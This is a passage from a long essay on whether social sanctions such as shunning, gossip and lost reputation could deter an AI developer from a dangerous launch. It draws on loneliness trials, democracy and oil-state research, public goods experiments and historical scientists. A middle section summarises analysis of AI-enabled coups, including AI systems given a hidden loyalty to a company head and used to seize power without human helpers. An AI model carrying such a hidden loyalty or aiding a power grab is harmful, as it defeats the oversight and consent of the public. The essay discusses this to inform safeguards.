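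People's need for company might not shrink. Cowen expects charisma and meeting in person to matter more as machines take over the work of knowing things, and says he has made about two and a half times as many in-person appearances since GPT-4 came out. People with more free time may also want more friends. If so, shunning would do little practical damage but could still leave someone lonely.

### Artificial companions

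A lonely developer might not need people for company either. An AI system can talk to her at any hour, remember what she said last month and praise her as often as she likes. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which about three quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion. If a machine can satisfy the wish for affection and approval, other people lose the main thing they could still withhold from someone who has everything else.

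Some earlier studies, also cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that AI companions reduced loneliness and helped users feel heard. Two recent randomised trials are less encouraging. The psychologist Ruo-Ning Li and her colleagues assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI friend, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal, according to UBC's *Texting a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Li had expected the chatbot to do about as well as the fellow student. Texting a fellow student reduced loneliness by about 9 per cent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

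In the other trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either chatted with Replika, a popular companion system, or played word games. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that among the 183 participants, 21 days of daily Replika use made no overall difference to loneliness or to relationships with other people. When the researchers checked again four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

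Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen to use the companion system Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it more intensively, or confided in it more, spent less time with other people in person and had slightly lower well-being. This does not prove that the chatbots caused these differences. The researchers took account of how people felt at the start, but they measured time spent with others only in the second survey, so some users may have turned to the chatbot because they were already seeing less of their friends.

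Users' descriptions suggest that most do not think of the chatbot as a replacement for a lover. Of the 331 still using chatbots at the second survey, 42 per cent described theirs as a supportive companion, 40 per cent as a tool or assistant, and fewer than 4 per cent as a romantic or intimate partner. Zhang and colleagues did not ask whether a chatbot's good opinion was worth as much as a person's. Li's trial comes closer to an answer, because a randomly chosen stranger did more good than a chatbot designed to be an ideal friend. However, the stranger was also a fellow student and might have become a real friend on campus.

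The trials show only that a few weeks with recent systems did not make ordinary people less lonely. None of the participants had been shunned, and someone whom nobody will talk to might greatly value even a poor substitute for human company. Companion systems will probably also improve, and children who grow up with them may feel differently about them.

Better conversation may not be enough to make a machine's praise valuable. Praise means something when the speaker might have thought otherwise, but a machine built to admire its owner would admire anyone who owned it. A company could build a machine that judged people honestly. Its praise would be worth more, but it might tell the developer that she had no right to gamble with everyone's lives. She could keep replacing it until she found one that approved of her. She would know that she had chosen it for its approval, but she might still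 enjoy the praise, since people choose their friends in much the same way and most seem able to enjoy their friends' compliments.

### A shunned person who has everything else

Suppose a developer called Carol launched a system she thought had a one in ten chance of killing everyone. It worked and everyone is now rich, but most people want nothing to do with her. She has all the goods she could use. Her husband and six close friends have stood by her, and her machines tell her every morning that she saved the world.

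Carol has affection. Love depends less on a favourable judgement than esteem does, and a mother may go on loving a son whose conduct appals her. If some of Carol's friends think she was right, she also has people to talk to, and even esteem.

But she cannot choose her company. If she joins a choir, the other singers leave, and the mathematician she most admires does not answer her letters. When she does something good, few people outside her circle take notice, and nobody they trust will vouch for her. Her friends suffer too, because some of the contempt for Carol falls on anyone seen with her. Over a life of several centuries, six friends may come to seem very few.

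She also has no good way to find out whether she deserves the contempt. Her friends are loyal and her machines flatter her, so their approval can't reassure her much if she begins to have doubts.

How much Carol minds this depends on why she took the risk. If she wanted to live for centuries in comfort with people she loves, she has most of what she wanted. If she wanted to be first, nobody can change the fact that she was. She has lost far more if she hoped that humanity would be grateful, or that the best scientists of her time would accept her as one of them. Neither machines nor her friends can give her those people's good opinion.

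Few people are entirely indifferent to what others think of them. Brennan and Pettit suggest that most of us would regard such a person as almost a moral monster. But they observe that people protect their self-respect by spending time with those who share their values and think well of them. Carol could do the same, and might gradually decide that only her friends had ever understood what she did.

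The threat of contempt is therefore most likely to deter a developer who expects the world to thank her, but she would have to believe before the launch that it might never do so.

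## Power over others when everyone is rich

The singers could walk out on Carol because she had no power over them. If her system had also given her control of the police, or of the payments everyone lived on, they might have stayed and sung. People can shun someone only if they are free to do so, and a developer who gained enough power could take away that freedom. Whether she would want such power in a world of plenty depends on what she wants it for.

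### Four reasons to want power

Some people want power for the goods it brings. Acemoglu and Robinson note in *Our Argument* (2006) that the rich may use their money to gain power, and that people who gain power without money tend to become rich afterwards.

Others want power for security. A president who has jailed his opponents may fear that they will jail him if he loses the next election, so he might cling to office even if it paid nothing.

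Power also lets people shape the future. Someone may want humanity to settle Mars or live by a particular religion, whatever everyone else prefers. And some people simply enjoy being obeyed.

Abundance directly weakens only one motive for seeking power, the desire for goods. Nobody needs to become a minister to get a fine house if fine houses are nearly free. Abundance could either weaken or strengthen the desire to hold power for security. A president who can expect a safe and comfortable retirement has less reason to stay in office, but one who expects prison has more reason to, because the life he would lose outside prison has become longer and more pleasant.

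Power to shape the future would probably become more attractive, since each decision would affect far more resources. In *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar argues that once AI systems are used throughout the economy, the government and the military, the goals people have built into them will become the main force shaping the future. Abundance would not make someone who enjoys being obeyed any more satisfied, unless obedient machines were enough. They probably wouldn't be enough for someone who enjoys getting her way against other people's wishes.

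### Why the rich might not bother to seize power

Democracies have hardly ever collapsed in rich countries. In *Capitalism, Development, and Democracy* (2004), the political scientist Adam Przeworski found that the richest democracy to fall in the second half of the twentieth century was Argentina in 1976, when income per person was $6,055 in 1985 dollars.

| Income per person (1985 dollars) | Yearly chance that a democracy collapses | Expected life of a democracy |
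|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 8.9% | 11 years |
| $1,001 to $3,000 | 3.7% | 27 years |
| $3,001 to $6,055 | 1.6% | 61 years |
| Above $6,055 | None collapsed | No limit observed |

About seventy democracies fell in poorer countries. Thirty-five democracies spent a total of about 1,000 years above the Argentine income level, and all survived.

Boix and Stokes set out one explanation. Suppose rival groups can either accept election results and share the country's income, or fight for a dictatorship that gives the winner all of it. Extra income is worth less to people who already have a lot, so the winner gains less from taking everything in a rich country. A poor country also recovers faster from the damage caused by fighting.

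The size of the prize is not enough to explain the pattern, because the stakes may grow with income. A wealthy family might receive twice the average income under democracy. A coup would give it three times the average if the army sided with the family, and only the average if the army opposed it. On the logarithmic curve, the family can expect to gain from a coup if the chance of success is above 63 per cent, however rich the country is.

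Przeworski's model adds a further penalty for losing. Defeated capitalists lose their property and have to work for a living, so they enjoy their remaining income less. If this reduces the utility of their income by a tenth, the family still needs a 63 per cent chance of success in the poorest country the model allows, but 77 per cent in a country a thousand times richer. Przeworski warns that this assumption is crucial. In an abundant world nobody would have to work for a living, so the penalty would have to be something else, such as prison or death, which would be a terrible loss for someone with centuries of comfort ahead of her.

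SSRC's *Anxieties of Democracy and Distribution* objects that explanations of this kind treat "the rich" and "the poor" as if each could act as one person. Its simpler explanation is that politicians in rich countries have good options after losing an election. When Jimmy Carter lost the American presidency in 1980, he could write books, join company boards and, if he wished, become richer than he ever could have in office, so he had no reason to consider using the military to stay in power.

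A rich society could also afford to keep everybody content. If the economy grew ten times larger than in the example from Bostrom and colleagues, 0.5% of its output would give everyone a comfortable income. The people in charge would give up almost nothing by sharing, so they would have little reason to fight the public over money. But someone planning to seize power could promise the same income, and people might not risk losing it by resisting.

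In an online discussion of *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of notes on how AI might put power in a few hands, one participant uses Norway to make a version of this argument. The participant accepts that democracy arose partly because rulers needed people, but doubts that it would end if rulers stopped needing them. Once there is enough to make everyone fairly rich, the participant argues, betting on a coup becomes less appealing because people's selfish wants are closer to being satisfied. Norway did not become much more authoritarian when it grew rich from oil. The participant expects that it would remain a democracy even if income from natural resources rose to 95 per cent of its economy, and that its poorest tenth would then live better than the richest tenth in any large Western country today.

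Another participant replied that the Congo and Nigeria are more typical of countries with valuable resources. The first participant answered that his argument covers only countries that were already rich and democratic, and that all of these had stayed democratic. He knew of one such country, and conceded that its oil income is far below 95 per cent of the economy.

Norway also had an unusual start. According to VoxEU's *Norway's wealth*, Norwegian law made the oil and gas common property before any oil had been produced, and the government has since taken about 80 per cent of the profit that comes from owning the resource. The Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Case Study* says that most Norwegian parties broadly agree on how to manage the money. Norwegians therefore decided who would own the oil before anyone had grown powerful by selling it, whereas private companies already own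 most of the leading AI systems.

A more serious objection in the same discussion is that quarrels over identity may become more common if rulers no longer have to worry about revolts and wealth no longer limits what each group can do. Each side may come to fear that losing would destroy it. According to SSRC, rivals can divide money, so the loser of an election loses only part of it, but they can't easily compromise over religion or ethnicity. A dispute about which values to build into a superintelligence could be as hard to settle, and abundance would not make either side feel safe about losing.

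Przeworski's evidence also suggests that growth does not bring dictatorships down and, if anything, makes them more secure. Singapore was still a dictatorship, by his definition, at an income of $18,300 per person. Other researchers dispute his claim that rising income does little to bring about democracy. If wealth tends to preserve whatever system is in place, abundance might help a developer keep power she had seized shortly beforehand.

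A leader can also become a dictator without a coup. In 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled human power grabs*, the researcher Tom Davidson describes a more recent pattern in mature democracies, in which voters who are unhappy with the system elect a leader who then removes the limits on his own power. Higher incomes would prevent this only if low incomes were making voters unhappy.

### When rulers need people less

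The Intelligence Curse, an online essay series, makes the opposing case. It extends Rudolf's point that governments would have less reason to look after citizens whose work they did not need. Citizens can now bargain with their rulers partly because rulers also need them as soldiers, and machines that could fight would end that need too. Leaders might still educate their citizens and listen to them, but only because they thought it right.

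The essays draw on research by MacInnes and colleagues about ancient warfare. Bronze weapons were very effective, but bronze was scarce, so a small elite of charioteers dominated the battlefield. When smiths learned to work iron, rulers could arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry replaced the charioteers, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. An army of robots might reverse this change, since whoever owned the robots would not need human soldiers.

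The Intelligence Curse accepts that under abundance, people could lose all their power and still be alive and comfortable. Its best case is a world like a much richer and more unequal Norway, in which people without capital could no longer change anything important. Someone might have power there because an uncle had once worked at OpenAI. A developer who wanted lasting rank for her family might find that world appealing. In a worse case, a few owners would have almost unlimited power, and everyone else's comfort would depend on their goodwill.

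Participants in the discussion of *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* disagree about whether the poor could rely on the goodwill of the powerful. One points out that a slightly altruistic trillionaire could prevent a humanitarian disaster with perhaps a millionth of her wealth. Another replies that some of the powerful would be kind and others would not, and asks why the poor should expect to end up under the kind ones.

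A thought experiment from the same discussion separates the effect of wealth from the effect of needing people. Imagine that a company invents tiny robots that could take over the world. If the robots work by themselves, the company does best by taking everything. If they work much better with human managers, the company gains by recruiting as many people as possible and sharing the proceeds. It could try to force people to manage the robots, but unwilling workers are less motivated and have to be watched. Both kinds of robot could create enormous wealth, but only the second gives the company a selfish reason to cooperate.

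### What oil states show

The phrase "intelligence curse" comes from the "resource curse", the theory that valuable natural resources, especially oil, tend to make a country's government worse. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner trace the political version to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. He called a country a *rentier state* if its government received large payments from abroad, for example for oil. Such a government did not need to tax its citizens, so it could ignore them, buy off pressure groups and repress dissidents. Later writers summed up the idea as "no representation without taxation", reversing an old slogan.

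Most published research supports some version of the theory, but Smith and Waldner think the pattern comes overwhelmingly from the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Oil producers in Latin America became democratic after the early 1980s, and Mexico and Indonesia ended long-standing dictatorships despite their oil. Smith and Waldner also find signs that oil has recently helped some new democracies last. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, conclude that researchers may be further from agreement than they were a decade earlier. One possibility they report is that oil stabilises whatever kind of government a country already has.

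Guyana is a good test of the theory, because its democracy was fragile when ExxonMobil found vast amounts of oil off its coast in 2015. In December 2018 the government lost a vote of no confidence. It delayed the required election for more than a year, lost it, and then took five months to concede. This looks like a government trying to stay in power because oil money was about to arrive.

Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, argue that oil was not the main cause. Most of the 11 people they interviewed, including politicians, diplomats and journalists, thought that oil may have added a reason to stay in office but that the main problem existed before oil. Guyanese politics is divided along ethnic lines, and the party with the most votes gets sole control of the presidency. A former auditor general told them that "oil or no oil, the problem would have been the same". The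 government has not built up a large force to repress its critics, and the share of workers in public jobs rose only from 22 to 23 per cent between late 2017 and early 2021. But Guyana has had large oil revenues for only a few years, so the effects could still appear.

A government can therefore live largely on money that its citizens did not earn and still remain democratic, particularly if it was democratic beforehand. This counts against the simplest form of the intelligence curse. But oil states have always needed human soldiers and workers. Smith and Waldner cite the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who explained the Iranian revolution of 1979 by the Shah's reliance on oil money and his lack of an alliance with any independent social class. His money might have saved him if it could have bought soldiers and workers that never deserted or went on strike.

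SSRC suggests a different reason for caution, which is that democracy may struggle in oil states because everyone depends on the same source of wealth, so whoever loses control of the government loses everything. Guyana now gets 92 per cent of its export earnings from oil. An economy in which AI did nearly all the work could be even more concentrated if one company or government controlled the AI. If many competing firms controlled it, the losers of an election would have other ways to make a living.

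### Coups without helpers

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to obey them, officials to carry out their orders, and workers to keep the economy going. Coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too.

AI could remove this dependence in several ways. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey him alone. The head of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty to her, which other institutions would use without knowing about that loyalty. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and gain a decisive advantage in strategy and weapons. Each would let someone seize power with the agreement of far fewer people, and perhaps of nobody else. Strikes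 would do little damage afterwards, and the new ruler could eventually replace even their own supporters.

This weakens the argument that rich people would not bother to seize power. In Przeworski's model, a wealthy plotter holds back because the army might turn on her, and she would be risking a good life for a small gain. AI could make her plot much less likely to fail. If her army consists of machines that are certain to obey, she no longer faces that risk. Even someone who expects little benefit from ruling might then attempt a coup.

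Forethought suggests that some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity, so safeguards could work by preventing such opportunities. Even very powerful people have a selfish reason to support those safeguards, since a rival might otherwise use AI against them. Hadshar adds that competition could keep similar systems in many hands, and that AI might make it easier for the public to see what its rulers are doing. Together, these would make people harder to dominate.

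Citizens might also have more time to defend their rights. *Income and the (Eventual) Rise of Democracy* (Debowicz, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) models people who divide their time between paid work and political activism. In the model, when wages rise in poor countries, people spend less time on activism and have fewer political liberties as a result. In rich countries the effect reverses, because people care more about their rights once they have plenty of goods. If machines did all the paid work, nobody would lose wages by spending time on activism. But activists could no longer threaten to stop working, so they would need some other way to make a ruler listen.

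### Critics who depend on the person they criticise

Suppose Carol controls the company whose machines make almost everything, and the company pays everyone a monthly income. A journalist writes that Carol had no right to take her gamble, and the journalist's next payment does not arrive. Carol may never need to withhold another payment. Other critics will probably keep quiet, and because they hear only praise for Carol, each may think that few other people object, so it's possible that nobody would shun her even if most people despised her.

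She could achieve much the same by controlling force or information. Her police could arrest the journalist. If her company ran the AI assistants people relied on for news, it could leave the article out of their answers, and most people would never know it existed.

None of this would make people think well of her. They would come to her parties and applaud her speeches, but her power would make it harder to tell who sincerely admired her. Power would still give her most of what she wanted if she only wanted to avoid being alone, jeered at or locked up.

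A developer who expects people to hate her for the gamble might even want to seize power over them to protect herself. Threats to punish her after a successful launch could then make her more dangerous, unless people also made sure that the launch would not give her that power.

Whether social sanctions would still work in a rich society depends partly on who could refuse an order from the people in charge. The power to refuse does little to restrain a ruler who can dismiss the people who hold it or replace them with machines. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, and that no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

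People also need to be able to leave. A critic is much safer if she can move to another country, or get her income and her AI from another company. The people in charge need to be able to leave safely too, because a ruler who can retire as comfortably as Carter did has less reason to silence her critics than one who expects to go to prison.

Finally, someone has to decide who gets what. Carol can punish the journalist because she can stop one person's payment. She couldn't do this if the law gave everyone an equal share and rival parties had to agree to change it. A law that one party can change alone offers less protection. In 2019 Guyana strictly limited how much oil money its government could spend. Two years later a new government rewrote the rules to allow more spending, and it raised the limit sharply again in 2024. That year it also announced free university places and a one-off cash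 grant, so many voters may have welcomed the change. But the government was able to change the rules meant to restrain it, and an AI company that promised to share its profits might be able to do the same.

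## How shunning and loss of reputation restrain people

Carol's critics need to be free to shun her, but shunning also has to change what people do. During the British miners' strike of 1984, people in the mining villages punished strike-breakers without help from the law. Football teams, bands and choirs expelled them, and in chapel they had to sing on their own. Fehr and Gächter (1999) quote this account in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* as an example of how people treat someone who leaves a shared effort to others.

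Shunning of this kind takes four steps. People see what someone has done, judge it by a shared standard, tell others, and enough of those who hear stop cooperating with the person. During a strike in a mining village, neighbours could see who went to work in the morning, and most of them thought it was wrong. When they called a man a "scab", anyone who heard knew what he had done and what to think of him, and the choir expelled him.

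The process can fail at any step. If each step has a 70 per cent chance of happening once the previous one has, the whole sequence happens only about a quarter of the time. The person also has to expect the sequence before acting, or it will not deter them.

Some people hold back even when nobody would punish them. *Human Pro-Social Motivation and the Maintenance of Social Order* describes internalised norms, backed by guilt and shame, as the first support of social order. Sanctions matter most for people who do not feel a particular act is wrong.

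### Who does the punishing

Suppose a village has 100 households and a builder whose scaffolding sometimes falls into the street. A household that hires someone from the next town instead pays $50 more. Each job the local builder loses makes him a little more careful, which is worth $1 to every household. One household's boycott is therefore worth $100 to the village, but that household gains only $1 of this and pays $50 extra. So each household would prefer that the others boycott the builder while it keeps hiring him.

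Economists call this *second-order free riding*. Second-order free riders leave it to others to punish ordinary free riders, who don't do their share of the work. If everyone leaves the punishing to others, nobody punishes the builder and he has no reason to change.

Esteem can solve the problem. Suppose the neighbours think better of a household that refuses to hire the builder, and the household would pay $60 for their good opinion. Refusing now gains the household $61 and costs it $50. The neighbours don't need a reward for admiring it because admiration takes no effort, as Brennan and Pettit point out.

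But this works only if the neighbours notice the refusal and approve of it. If they think the household is making a fuss, the household has another reason to hire the builder. Shunning is also harder when the wrongdoer is useful. People give up little by leaving a disagreeable man off a guest list, but refusing to work for the best laboratory in their field may end their careers.

### Paying to punish

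Fehr and Gächter tested whether people would punish free riders at a cost to themselves. They put 112 students in anonymous groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and could keep them or put any of them into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, including the person who gave it. If all four gave everything, each earned 32 tokens. But a student who gave nothing while the other three gave everything earned 44, and a student always earned more by keeping tokens than by giving them.

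The students played ten rounds like this and ten in which they could punish one another after seeing what each had given. Taking away 10 per cent of someone's earnings for the round cost the punisher one token, and taking away all of them cost 30. A purely selfish person would never punish anyone in the last round. If everyone were selfish and knew that the others were too, nobody would punish in earlier rounds either, and the option to punish would make no difference.

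Punishment raised average contributions from 7.5 tokens to 17.0 in groups that stayed together. In the final round with punishment, 82.5 per cent of students gave everything they had, while 53 per cent of the same students gave nothing in the final round without it.

Other students joined a new random group each round. They still punished, even though anyone who contributed more after being punished would probably benefit somebody else. Average contributions in these groups were 3.7 tokens without punishment and 11.5 with it. In a later version, no two people met more than once, so, as Elster (2005) notes, they had no reason to punish to build a reputation.

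Fehr and Gächter attribute this to contributors' anger at free riders. The further someone's contribution fell below the group average, the more points the others took away. In the fixed groups, a student who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average typically lost about two thirds of her earnings.

Second-order free riding may be less common than the village example suggests. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* reports that people who tend to leave contributing to others still punish low contributors about as much as more cooperative people do. The threat of punishment may also be enough on its own, since *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* reports that fear of punishment can raise contributions as much as punishment itself.

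These students paid small sums to fine strangers who could not find out who had punished them. An employee who criticises her company in public risks much more, and the company knows who she is.

### Votes and gossip

Expulsion from a group is closer to shunning than a fine is. In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (2005), Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman had 128 students play a similar 15-round game in groups of 16. Without votes on expulsion, average contributions fell from 67 per cent of the students' funds in the first round to 8 per cent in the last.

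In other games, students could vote after each round to expel members. If at least half the group voted against someone, that person had to join a second group, where people received half as much money each round and soon stopped contributing. Each person who voted for a successful expulsion paid about one US cent.

Among students who had already played without votes, contributions now started at 83 per cent and rose to about 98 per cent by the twelfth round. Average earnings also rose, even counting expelled members. Across all the games with voting, groups expelled fewer than three of their 16 members on average. A few votes against someone often served as a warning, and most low contributors responded by giving more.

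Everyone knew that no vote would follow the last round, and contributions collapsed in it. Cinyabuguma and colleagues suggest that people had been cooperating mainly out of fear, and that relying on the threat had kept them from learning to trust one another. A developer whose launch would leave others unable to punish her is in a similar position to a player in the last round.

*Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment* describes a follow-up in which participants could expel others only once, after the fifth of 15 rounds. In one version they could also vote after the tenth round to punish those who remained. The prospect of this second vote increased contributions beforehand.

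Shunning in a large society also depends on people passing on what they know. Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, studied this with 216 participants in groups of four. Each person received ten points a round, and the experimenters doubled the group's contributions and split them equally among its members. Everyone then moved to a new group, so a free rider could escape a bad reputation unless somebody told the new group about it.

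Everyone played three versions of the game for six rounds each. In one, they could only contribute. In another, they could also send a note about one member of their group to that person's next partners. In the third, those partners could also vote, before playing, to exclude someone for a round.

| Version of the game | Average contribution, out of 60 points |
|---|---|
| No gossip | 17.5 |
| Gossip | 29.8 |
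| Gossip and exclusion | 42.9 |

People used more than 80 per cent of their chances to gossip and wrote mostly about those who had given little. Gossip alone raised contributions, but they still fell from round to round. When people could also exclude someone, contributions rose over time, even though the excluded players, who missed 15 per cent of the rounds, counted as giving nothing.

Exclusion also led people to contribute more afterward. Excluded players gave about 2.9 points more when they returned, while other players' contributions rose by only about 0.3 points over the same period. But the excluded players had missed just one round and could earn their way back, whereas people who expect to remain outcasts whatever they do have less reason to improve.

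### When people punish the wrong person

Groups sometimes punish the members who contribute most. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the four-person token game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). Each token a student spent on punishment took three from the person punished. In every city, some students punished people who had given as much as they had, or more. This was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some cities, including Muscat and Athens, students punished high contributors about as much as free riders.

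| City | Average contribution without punishment, out of 20 | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no clear difference in the other five. Revenge is one likely reason, since students who had lost tokens in one round tended to punish high contributors in the next, perhaps because they assumed those contributors had punished them. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that generous people may annoy others by making them look selfish.

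Antisocial punishment was more common in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. The participants were students, who may not represent their countries well, and a correlation across so few places cannot show what caused the difference. Still, punishment plausibly helps most where people already agree about who deserves it.

Similarly, an engineer at an AI company who refuses to work on a dangerous launch may make the colleagues who stay feel accused. If they stop inviting her to lunch, social pressure favours the launch.

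*On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2004) calls letting people punish the punishers only a partial solution to this problem, and finds that it also reveals how strongly people want to retaliate.

Punishment can also leave groups worse off. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested 360 versions of the game on 7,100 people, varying features such as group size, the number of rounds and whether players could talk to each other. In the first set of experiments, punishment increased contributions from 73 to 80 per cent on average. But groups lost money both by punishing and by being punished, and on average they ended up slightly worse off. Punishment made groups 43 per cent better off in some versions and 44 per cent worse off in others. Whether players could communicate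 was the best predictor of its effect.

Some wasteful punishment would be worth it to prevent a catastrophe. The bigger problem with using these games as evidence about dangerous technology is their tiny stakes. Participants in the gossip experiment earned between about $2 and $12 on top of a fixed $5, so those who cooperated to keep their reputations gave up very little.

### What companies lose

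Losing people's trust can cost a company far more than legal penalties do. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied all 585 firms that American authorities took action against for misreporting their finances between 1978 and 2002. Courts and regulators imposed penalties averaging $23.5 million per firm. The firms' market value fell by 38 per cent on average as the news came out, a far greater loss.

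Part of that fall was a correction, since investors had been overpaying for the shares. Another part reflected the fines and settlements they expected. The researchers attribute the rest to lost reputation, meaning the future income a firm loses when customers, lenders and suppliers trust it less. For a firm worth $100 million before the news, the average loss of $38 million breaks down roughly as follows.

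| Reason for the loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Shares return to their true value | $9.3 million |
| Expected legal penalties | $3.3 million |
| Lost reputation | $25.3 million |

The loss of reputation is more than 7.5 times the legal penalty. It is what remains after subtracting the other two amounts, so any error in estimating them changes it too. But even a much smaller figure would exceed the fines. In a University of Washington press release, Karpoff said that firms that cheat lose customers and pay more to borrow.

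Pollution has a very different effect. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that firms that broke environmental laws lost market value, but only about as much as their legal penalties cost them. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the study examined 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and had figures for the fines in 148 cases. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999) had already concluded that legal penalties were the main deterrent to polluters.

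Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated this analysis and again found no significant loss of reputation. They found none in more recent data either, although one might have expected public concern about the environment to increase it.

The likely explanation is that the victims of fraud do business with the firm. A bank that has lent money on the strength of false accounts will charge more next time, or refuse to lend. It does this to protect itself, so nobody needs to persuade it. By contrast, a family living downstream from a chemical plant may never have bought anything from the company, so it has no business to withdraw. The company's customers still get the same chemicals at the same price.

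The accounting study supports this explanation. Firms lost more reputation if they relied more on *implicit contracts*, which are unwritten and so depend on trust. For example, a customer might buy a machine because she trusts its maker to keep supplying spare parts.

Companies seem to focus on repairing their reputations with the people whose opinion matters to them. In *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues classified 21,932 press releases and found that firms did more to improve their reputations after the public learned of serious environmental or social misconduct. Firms mostly aimed these efforts at consumers, and the efforts typically did not help the people harmed by the misconduct.

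A technology that might kill everyone endangers the developer's customers, lenders and staff as well as the rest of the public. Such a developer might therefore suffer as a fraudulent firm does, because the victims who trade with her can stop doing so.

A customer who leaves a fraudulent firm stops it from cheating her again, but one who cancels her subscription to an AI system is in as much danger as before and loses a useful product. If the system has a million subscribers, she cuts the developer's subscription income by only a millionth. She has no selfish reason to leave and would rather other people did. When the victims are the whole public, second-order free riding returns on an enormous scale, and the developer's position is closer to a polluter's than to a fraudster's.

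It would be different if the developer had told investors, insurers and business customers that her system had passed safety tests it had failed. They would have reason to doubt everything else she told them, including her accounts, and could protect themselves by going elsewhere. A developer is therefore likely to suffer much more from loss of reputation if she lies about a risk than if she takes it openly.

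Even when a company loses heavily, the person who made the decision may not bear the loss, because shareholders take most of the drop in market value. The accounting study cites conflicting research on whether directors suffer personally. Some researchers found little sign that they do, while others found that outside directors of firms accused of fraud lost seats on other companies' boards.

### Three scientists

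Individual scientists have also done things that many of their colleagues found appalling. The consequences have varied enormously.

Before the First World War, the German chemist Fritz Haber discovered how to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, which made cheap fertiliser possible. In April 1915 he supervised the war's first large chlorine attack, near Ypres in Belgium. The army promoted him to captain. His wife, the chemist Clara Immerwahr, shot herself soon afterwards. Some biographers think she was protesting against his work, although the evidence is thin.

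After Germany lost the war, Haber feared that the Allies would try him as a war criminal and went to Switzerland for a time, but no trial took place. In 1919 the Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded him the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on ammonia. Some scientists in the Allied countries objected, but he continued to run a leading institute in Berlin. He left Germany in 1933 because the Nazis were persecuting Jews, not because of his work on poison gas. The physicist Ernest Rutherford is said to have refused to shake his hand in England.

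Haber therefore faced no legal penalty and only a modest social one, mostly from foreigners. There is little sign that his example deterred anyone. Britain and France soon used gas too, and chemists on both sides worked on new kinds. James Conant, who helped the United States produce a poison gas called lewisite, later became president of Harvard. Armies mostly avoided using gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War, but fear of retaliation probably explains this better than Haber's reputation does.

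The physicist Edward Teller suffered much more from his colleagues' contempt. He had campaigned for the United States to build a hydrogen bomb, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, had opposed it. In 1954 the government held a hearing on whether Oppenheimer could be trusted with secrets. Teller testified that he would feel safer if public matters were in other hands, and Oppenheimer lost his security clearance.

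That summer at Los Alamos, an old friend refused to shake Teller's hand. Many other physicists avoided him for years. Teller had emigrated from Hungary, and most of his friends were physicists. He later said that losing them had affected him deeply.

Edward Teller faced no legal penalty, however, and kept his influence over weapons. He became director of the Livermore laboratory, which he had helped found, and advised generals and politicians for decades. In the 1980s he helped persuade President Reagan to pursue a defence against nuclear missiles.

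The physicists who shunned Edward Teller were mainly punishing him for testifying against Oppenheimer. Hans Bethe, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb but then worked on it, kept his colleagues' respect. The treatment of Teller did not stop scientists from designing bombs. It may have made some of them more reluctant to testify against a colleague, though this is hard to check.

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment as dangerous and unnecessary, and more than a hundred in China signed a statement against it within about a day. His university dismissed him. A court in Shenzhen then sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him three million yuan, more than $400,000.

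Dr He seems to have expected admiration. He had prepared videos to introduce his work to the public, and he told the conference where he defended it that he felt proud. He could also have taken encouragement from Robert Edwards, who faced harsh criticism for his work on in vitro fertilisation and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2010. Several foreign scientists knew about Dr He's plans, and some advised him to stop, but none made them public in time.

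Dr He's punishment probably deterred others for a while. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos too, but scientists strongly opposed the plan, officials responded coolly, and he did not announce any births. It is hard to know how much the condemnation contributed, because Dr He also went to prison and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. The deterrent may be fading. Dr He returned to research after leaving prison in 2022, and by 2025 American start-ups were raising money to study embryo editing.

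### When sanctions work

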